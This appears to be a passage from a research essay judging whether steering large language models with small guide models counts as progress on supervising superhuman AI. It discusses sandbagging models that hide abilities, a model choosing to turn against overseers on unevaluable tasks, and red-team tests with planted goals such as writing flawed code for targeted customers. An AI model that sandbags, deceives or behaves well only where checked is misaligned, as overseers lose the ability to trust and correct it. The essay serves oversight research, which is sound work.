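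*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) used a method that needs no demonstrations, adding random noise to the weights. Sandbagging models often improved before getting worse, while ordinary models only got worse. Taylor and colleagues found a much smaller effect. With the best amount of noise, their models' scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger reliably.

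All these recoveries may be easier than recovering an ability from a model that really deceives. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may follow a simple rule, whereas a model could hide an ability for reasons that depend on its situation in far more complicated ways. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that a method may succeed on a test model because the model's secret is easy to extract, rather than because the method is strong. The paper builds its test models in stages, one of which makes them harder to unlock by prompting and another harder to unlock by training.

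### The leap of faith

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team when its weak-to-strong experiments appeared, calls it a "leap of faith" to rely on generalization for tasks that nobody can evaluate. Developers may have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and perhaps a few very expensive checks on the hard ones. But a superhuman model should be able to recognise when they are taking the leap, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them. Leike would rather use weak-to-strong generalization to validate other methods or to make human feedback go further.

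Steering requires a similar leap wherever the guide pair cannot judge the text. The leap is easier to overlook because the log-ratio has a value for every token, even when that value is unrelated to the harm in question. A capable strong model might find these cases without knowing anything about the guide pair. It could infer from the subject alone that a model with a few billion parameters cannot follow a research-level proof or an unusual piece of security code.

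Leike proposes checking a model's claims against each other in as many ways as possible. The model should give consistent answers when asked the same question in different ways, its behaviour should match its explanations, and its work on a whole task should match its work on the parts. A model that passes every check is either truthful or an extremely consistent liar. Each added check makes consistent lying harder, and Leike hopes to make it too hard for even the best models.

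A log-ratio compares the text with a small model's preferences, not with the strong model's other claims, so it is not a check of this kind. Comparing the drafts that search produces could be one. If 16 answers to the same question give different accounts of how a program handles doses, their disagreement is evidence that some are wrong, but the search keeps only the answer with the best score. This comparison would take almost no extra compute, but it would not catch a model that gives the same false account every time.

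## Why some researchers count steering results as evidence about alignment

Despite these limits, several research groups present steering by small models as progress on supervising superhuman AI. Zhou and colleagues make the claim most directly, calling weak-to-strong search "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization" whenever the guide pair is weaker than the model it steers. They cite the 2023 training experiments as its origin.

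Later papers use broader terms. Ding and colleagues introduce their tree search with the worry that large models may come to behave in ways human annotators cannot judge. They regard training on weak labels as an early answer that gives no control while a model writes, and they offer tree search to supply it. Zhu and colleagues, who built the selective method TUSA, call guidance by small models "an effective paradigm for scalable oversight". A survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), had already classed methods in which weaker models guide stronger ones as scalable oversight. *Aligner* (2024) trains a small model to rewrite a stronger model's answers and presents the combination as reliable, scalable supervision. Developers can also train the strong model on the rewritten answers, so Aligner is partly a training method.

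*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), which studies models that generate images and video, uses "weak-to-strong generalization" more narrowly, only for training a strong model under weak supervision. It lists proxy-tuning, emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search separately, as decoding methods.

### A technique or a model of the problem

Part of the disagreement is about what weak-to-strong generalization is, which contributors to the Alignment Forum have also debated. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy in which a small model represents the human and a large one represents the superhuman system. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* accordingly calls it an "empirical verification framework" for alignment techniques. On this view, it simulates the problem and is not itself an alignment technique.

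Some researchers treat weak-to-strong generalization as a technique. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes it as a promising approach to aligning superhuman models, and Ansh lists it with scalable oversight as one of two approaches to weak supervision. The term also refers to a phenomenon, in which a student model performs better than the flawed labels it was trained on. Turning the phenomenon into a technique requires specifying what people would label and how the strong model would train on those labels.

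The ambiguity matters for steering because the small model's role is different there. In the training experiments, it stood in for the people who would replace it in real use. In steering, the small models remain in the finished system, and people supervise only them. A steering experiment can therefore be read as an analogy, like the one from 2023, with the guide pair representing human supervisors. It can also be read as a direct test of the guide pair as the proposed tool, on large models much less capable than the ones it is meant for.

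The case for steering is more attractive if the guide pair itself is the tool for overseeing a superhuman model. People can judge most of what a model with a few billion parameters writes, so they could supervise its tuning fairly well. They could not supervise the step from the small model to the superhuman one, which would depend on the log-ratio of the pair's probabilities.

### Saving training cost is a different claim

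Most of these papers also make a practical claim, that a developer can tune one small model and reuse it to steer larger ones without tuning them. Zhou and colleagues list this "model up-scaling" and weak-to-strong generalization as separate uses of their method. Other papers rely mainly on the practical claim. Hu and colleagues report their tests of small guides under the heading "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", but the reasons they give for using a small guide are lower latency and greater flexibility.

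The two claims concern nearly opposite situations. A developer who wants to save money has good preference data but too little compute to tune the large model, so steering succeeds if it matches what direct tuning would have achieved. A developer facing the oversight problem may have plenty of compute but lacks people who can tell good answers from bad ones. Matching direct tuning doesn't help this developer, who needs something better than direct tuning on unreliable judgements.

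Two studies give the practical claim good support. *GenARM* (2024) trains a single small model whose log-probability for a text serves as the reward, so the steered probability of each token is

L(v) × G(v)^(1/β), rescaled to add up to 1

where L is the large model's probability for token v and G is the guide's. The team tuned a 7B guide on a preference dataset called UltraFeedback. They used it to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had learned from example answers but not from preferences. For comparison, they took versions of the same models that their developers had tuned directly on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization (DPO). On AlpacaEval 2.0, steering beat direct tuning at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B and recovered more than 70% of its gain at 70B.

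*LLMdoctor* (2026) used the same models and benchmark with a different 7B guide. It finds the words that matter in a preferred answer by comparing each token's probability under a prompt that asks the model to be helpful and one that asks it to be lazy. The steered 70B model beat the unsteered 7B Tulu 2 model in 82.5% of comparisons, versus 82.0% for direct tuning. With 805 prompts, chance can easily move such a win rate by a point, so the two methods performed equally well.

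These results should encourage developers with limited compute. But in both studies the guide and the directly tuned models learned from the same preference data, so neither study shows what happens when the available preferences are poor.

### From small guides to human supervisors

To apply results like these to superhuman AI, an advocate has to argue by analogy that a small model guiding a large one is like a person overseeing a superhuman one. The advocate must also claim that the steered model's better scores on tests of what people want show that its alignment has improved, and that the gap between guide and model is the same kind of gap that will separate people from superhuman systems. Finally, the advocate must argue that the gains should continue because they have held up as models have grown. Zhou and colleagues do not spell out these steps.

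The comparison between small guide models and human supervisors has some merit. A supervisor only has to prefer good answers, not produce them, and in weak-to-strong search, 7B guides improved models that were much stronger than the guides.

The obvious objection is that the small guide models learned their judgement from a better source. This clearly applies to Zhou and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where they tuned GPT-2 on preferences generated by a reward model they had built from Llama-2-7B, which is more than fifty times GPT-2's size. For film reviews, the preferences came from a classifier trained to recognise positive reviews.

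The errors in these preferences were also unusually harmless. Zhou and colleagues picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, with odds that favored the higher-reward answer more as the gap in reward grew. An answer with a reward one point higher was preferred 73% of the time. The 2023 experiments showed that a model can learn despite random errors like these, but people judging work they do not understand would probably make the same mistakes repeatedly.

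The history of the 7B guides is less well documented. Zhou and colleagues used existing models for both pairs. According to *GenARM*, the developers of the tuned Tulu model used UltraFeedback, and *LLMdoctor* cites the UltraFeedback paper with the subtitle "Boosting Language Models with Scaled AI Feedback". The Zephyr paper's subtitle refers to "direct distillation" of alignment, and distillation means training one model on another's outputs. These details suggest that an AI system supplied the judgements behind both guides. They do not establish how capable that system was, although someone building such a dataset would normally choose a judge stronger than a 7B model.

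Defenders can reply that the weak supervisors used in 2023 were also trained on correct labels, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes. Under Ansh's rule for the method, a small model can represent a human if it is the only model in the experiment trained on correct labels from the same kind of data. People also learn their judgement from teachers and textbooks, so a fair stand-in for a human supervisor needs some competence.

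This is a good reply to the complaint about the guides' training, but the main test of weak-to-strong search has trouble meeting the other half of Ansh's rule. The large models in that test were chat and instruct models. Their developers had already tuned them with far better supervision than a 7B guide provides, so they had received much of the supervision that the experiment would need to withhold. Zhou and colleagues chose these models because they reasoned that a model has to follow instructions well before anyone can study weak-to-strong generalization in instruction-following. The GPT-2 experiments are cleaner because their large models were only pretrained.

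If the guide pair is the proposed tool rather than a stand-in for people, we would expect it to have good training data in real use. However, people labelling that data would get some difficult comparisons wrong that a strong AI judge can label correctly. An experimenter could measure how much this matters by relabelling the guide's preference data with a judge weaker than the model to be steered, then repeating the experiment.

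### Who marks the answers

One argument for treating a higher AlpacaEval score as better alignment is that RLHF trains models towards what people prefer, which is also what AlpacaEval estimates. If developers accept a higher win rate as a sign that RLHF has worked, they should accept it for steering too.

The difficulty is that the main test of weak-to-strong search relied on GPT-4-turbo as the judge. Every steered model lost most of its comparisons with GPT-4-turbo's own answers, so by this measure the judge was more capable than all the models it judged. A developer with such a judge does not face the oversight problem, because the developer could use its verdicts to train the strong model directly, but no such judge would exist for a superhuman model.

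In the sentiment and summarisation experiments, the same reward model labelled the training data for the GPT-2 guide and graded the larger model's answers. The score therefore measures how much of a known reward was transferred through GPT-2 to the larger model. Ding and colleagues also scored answers with reward models and, like Zhou and colleagues, call them "gold" reward models.

Zhou and colleagues rescored the AlpacaEval answers with two reward models, UltraRM and Starling, and search scored higher than the other methods on both. But UltraRM comes from the same paper as UltraFeedback, so it is not an independent check for the Tulu guide. Starling comes from a different group, so it is better evidence that the improvement isn't an artefact of using one particular judge.

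An experiment needs a grader who knows more than the supervisor, so using a strong judge is not in itself a flaw. Burns and colleagues had answer keys for this purpose. The weakness is that AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly requests that a 7B model can evaluate reasonably well, and the win rate does not separate those requests from any it can't. The benchmark would be much more informative if it also recorded where the guide preferred the worse answer, because an experimenter could then check whether the steered model improved on those requests too.

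### The size and kind of the gap

Steering experiments have covered large gaps in size. GPT-2 steered Llama-3-8B, which has more than sixty times as many parameters. The guide in TUSA has 4 million parameters and steers models up to two thousand times larger. Zhu and colleagues call the guide a "Weak Specialist" and the large model a "Strong Generalist". These terms suggest a defence of the analogy with human oversight, because people may be worse than a superhuman system at almost everything and still be the specialists on what people want.

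The gap that matters is between what the strong model can do and what its supervisor can judge, and parameter counts measure it poorly. GPT-2 cannot write a summary as well as Llama-3-8B, but after tuning it can evidently tell better summaries from worse ones often enough to help. A person may not be able to tell a superhuman system's better drug designs from its worse ones.

TUSA's own measurements count against the comparison with oversight. The combined system performed better when it no longer used the guide on tokens where the guide had low confidence. This is sensible for a chatbot, but a superhuman model would then act without supervision whenever its supervisor was unsure, and oversight is supposed to cover those cases.

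Burns and colleagues named two ways their experiments differ from real supervision of superhuman AI. Steering avoids one, because the large models are frozen and cannot learn to imitate their supervisors' errors. The other still applies, because the large models had probably seen many human-level examples of the tasks during pretraining.

The hope that the trend will continue rests on fairly steady results. Weak-to-strong search raised AlpacaEval win rates by roughly 3 to 5 points whether a model began at 10% or at 34%. But GenARM recovered the smallest share of direct tuning's gain on the largest model. Gan and colleagues, testing guidance at uncertain tokens, found large swings between model pairs and tasks, including a rise of 0.48 and a fall of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. In training experiments by Yang and colleagues, when the gap between the weak and strong models was wider, more of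 the failures fell in cases that only the strong model understood. People or better AI systems can still grade all of these models, so the trend can't show what happens once graders stop understanding the answers.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The simplest test would keep one guide pair fixed and steer a series of ever larger models from the same family, scoring each by the performance gap recovered (PGR). It would also need the large models' starting scores. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

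| Large model | Guide alone | Large model, no steering | Steered | Directly tuned | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 22 | 34 | 40 | 70% |
| Medium | 20 | 40 | 46 | 60 | 65% |
| Large | 20 | 49 | 50 | 80 | 50% |

The steered score rises at every size, but the improvement from steering shrinks from 12 points to 1. Most of that decline does not show up in PGR because the large model starts so far ahead of the guide. The argument from the trend would be much stronger if both PGR and the improvement held steady across a wide range of sizes.

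Researchers have run parts of this experiment. *GenARM* and *LLMdoctor* each used a 7B guide to steer models across a tenfold range of sizes, but their results differ for the largest model, where GenARM fell well short of direct tuning and LLMdoctor matched it. Neither paper reports performance gap recovered (PGR), and GenARM's figure of 70% uses the unsteered 70B model as its baseline. Zhou and colleagues steered four models with GPT-2 and compared them with directly tuned versions. PGR could be calculated from their results, but the four models came from three families, so they differed in more than size.

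A second experiment would test for transferred alignment by measuring whether steering improves a property that the guide judges no better than chance, such as whether a program contains a subtle vulnerability. To check the guide's accuracy, the experimenter would first have the guide pair rank perhaps 1,000 pairs of answers that differ in that property but match in length and style. A guide at chance would usually rank between 47% and 53% of them correctly. Zhu and colleagues came closest to this first step when they measured their guide's entropy, but entropy shows how sure a guide is, not whether it is right. The studies by Zhou, Ding and their colleagues, along with GenARM and LLMdoctor, report overall scores and do not include this test.

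Testing steering against deception would require a strong model with a planted hidden aim. Ansh describes how such a test could work for oversight methods in general. A red team prepares copies of the strong model that try to defeat the method, and a blue team has to use those copies and show that the method still works. For steering, the red team might train a model to write flawed code for certain customers, while the blue team chooses the guide pair and the steering strength without knowing which customers are targeted. The test would measure how often the model writes flawed code for those customers with and without steering.

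Ansh thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques. Some of them read the strong model's internal activity, so the red team has to be allowed to reshape that activity, perhaps far more than a real scheming model could. This objection applies less to steering, which uses only the strong model's text or token probabilities. A commenter on the post is more pessimistic and expects that no weak-to-strong generalization technique will do well on such a test, though some scalable oversight techniques will. Researchers have already built suitable models for studies of sandbagging, including the password-locked ones, so a first trial with an existing guide pair would take little work. The main steering studies used ordinary models and did not run such a trial.

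Sandwiching puts the strong model between two groups of people. Non-experts supervise it on a subject where it is more capable than they are, and experts score the result. The non-experts never see the experts' answers. In a medical version, people without medical training would compare pairs of answers to patients' questions. The developer would tune a small model on their choices, steer a large model with the resulting guide pair, and ask doctors to grade its answers. Doctors would also grade answers from the large model without steering, tuned directly on the non-experts' choices, and tuned on doctors' choices. The last of these would serve as the strong ceiling.

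This design answers several of the objections, because the supervision is weak and the judges play no part in it. If the steered model beat both the unsteered model and the one tuned directly on the non-experts' choices, steering would have made good use of weak human judgement. The main tests of steering larger models with small guides have so far relied on automatic judges. GenARM, for instance, used a 7B guide to steer a 65B model towards helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 graded the answers.

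Ansh suggests running such tests in fields where the work is difficult but easy to check, such as the design of secure cryptography, and hoping that success there carries over to fields where nobody can check the work. He also points out that a scheming model could probably tell these fields apart and behave well only in the ones people can check. So for a good sandwiching result to count as evidence about alignment, steering would also have to work against a goal deliberately planted in the model.
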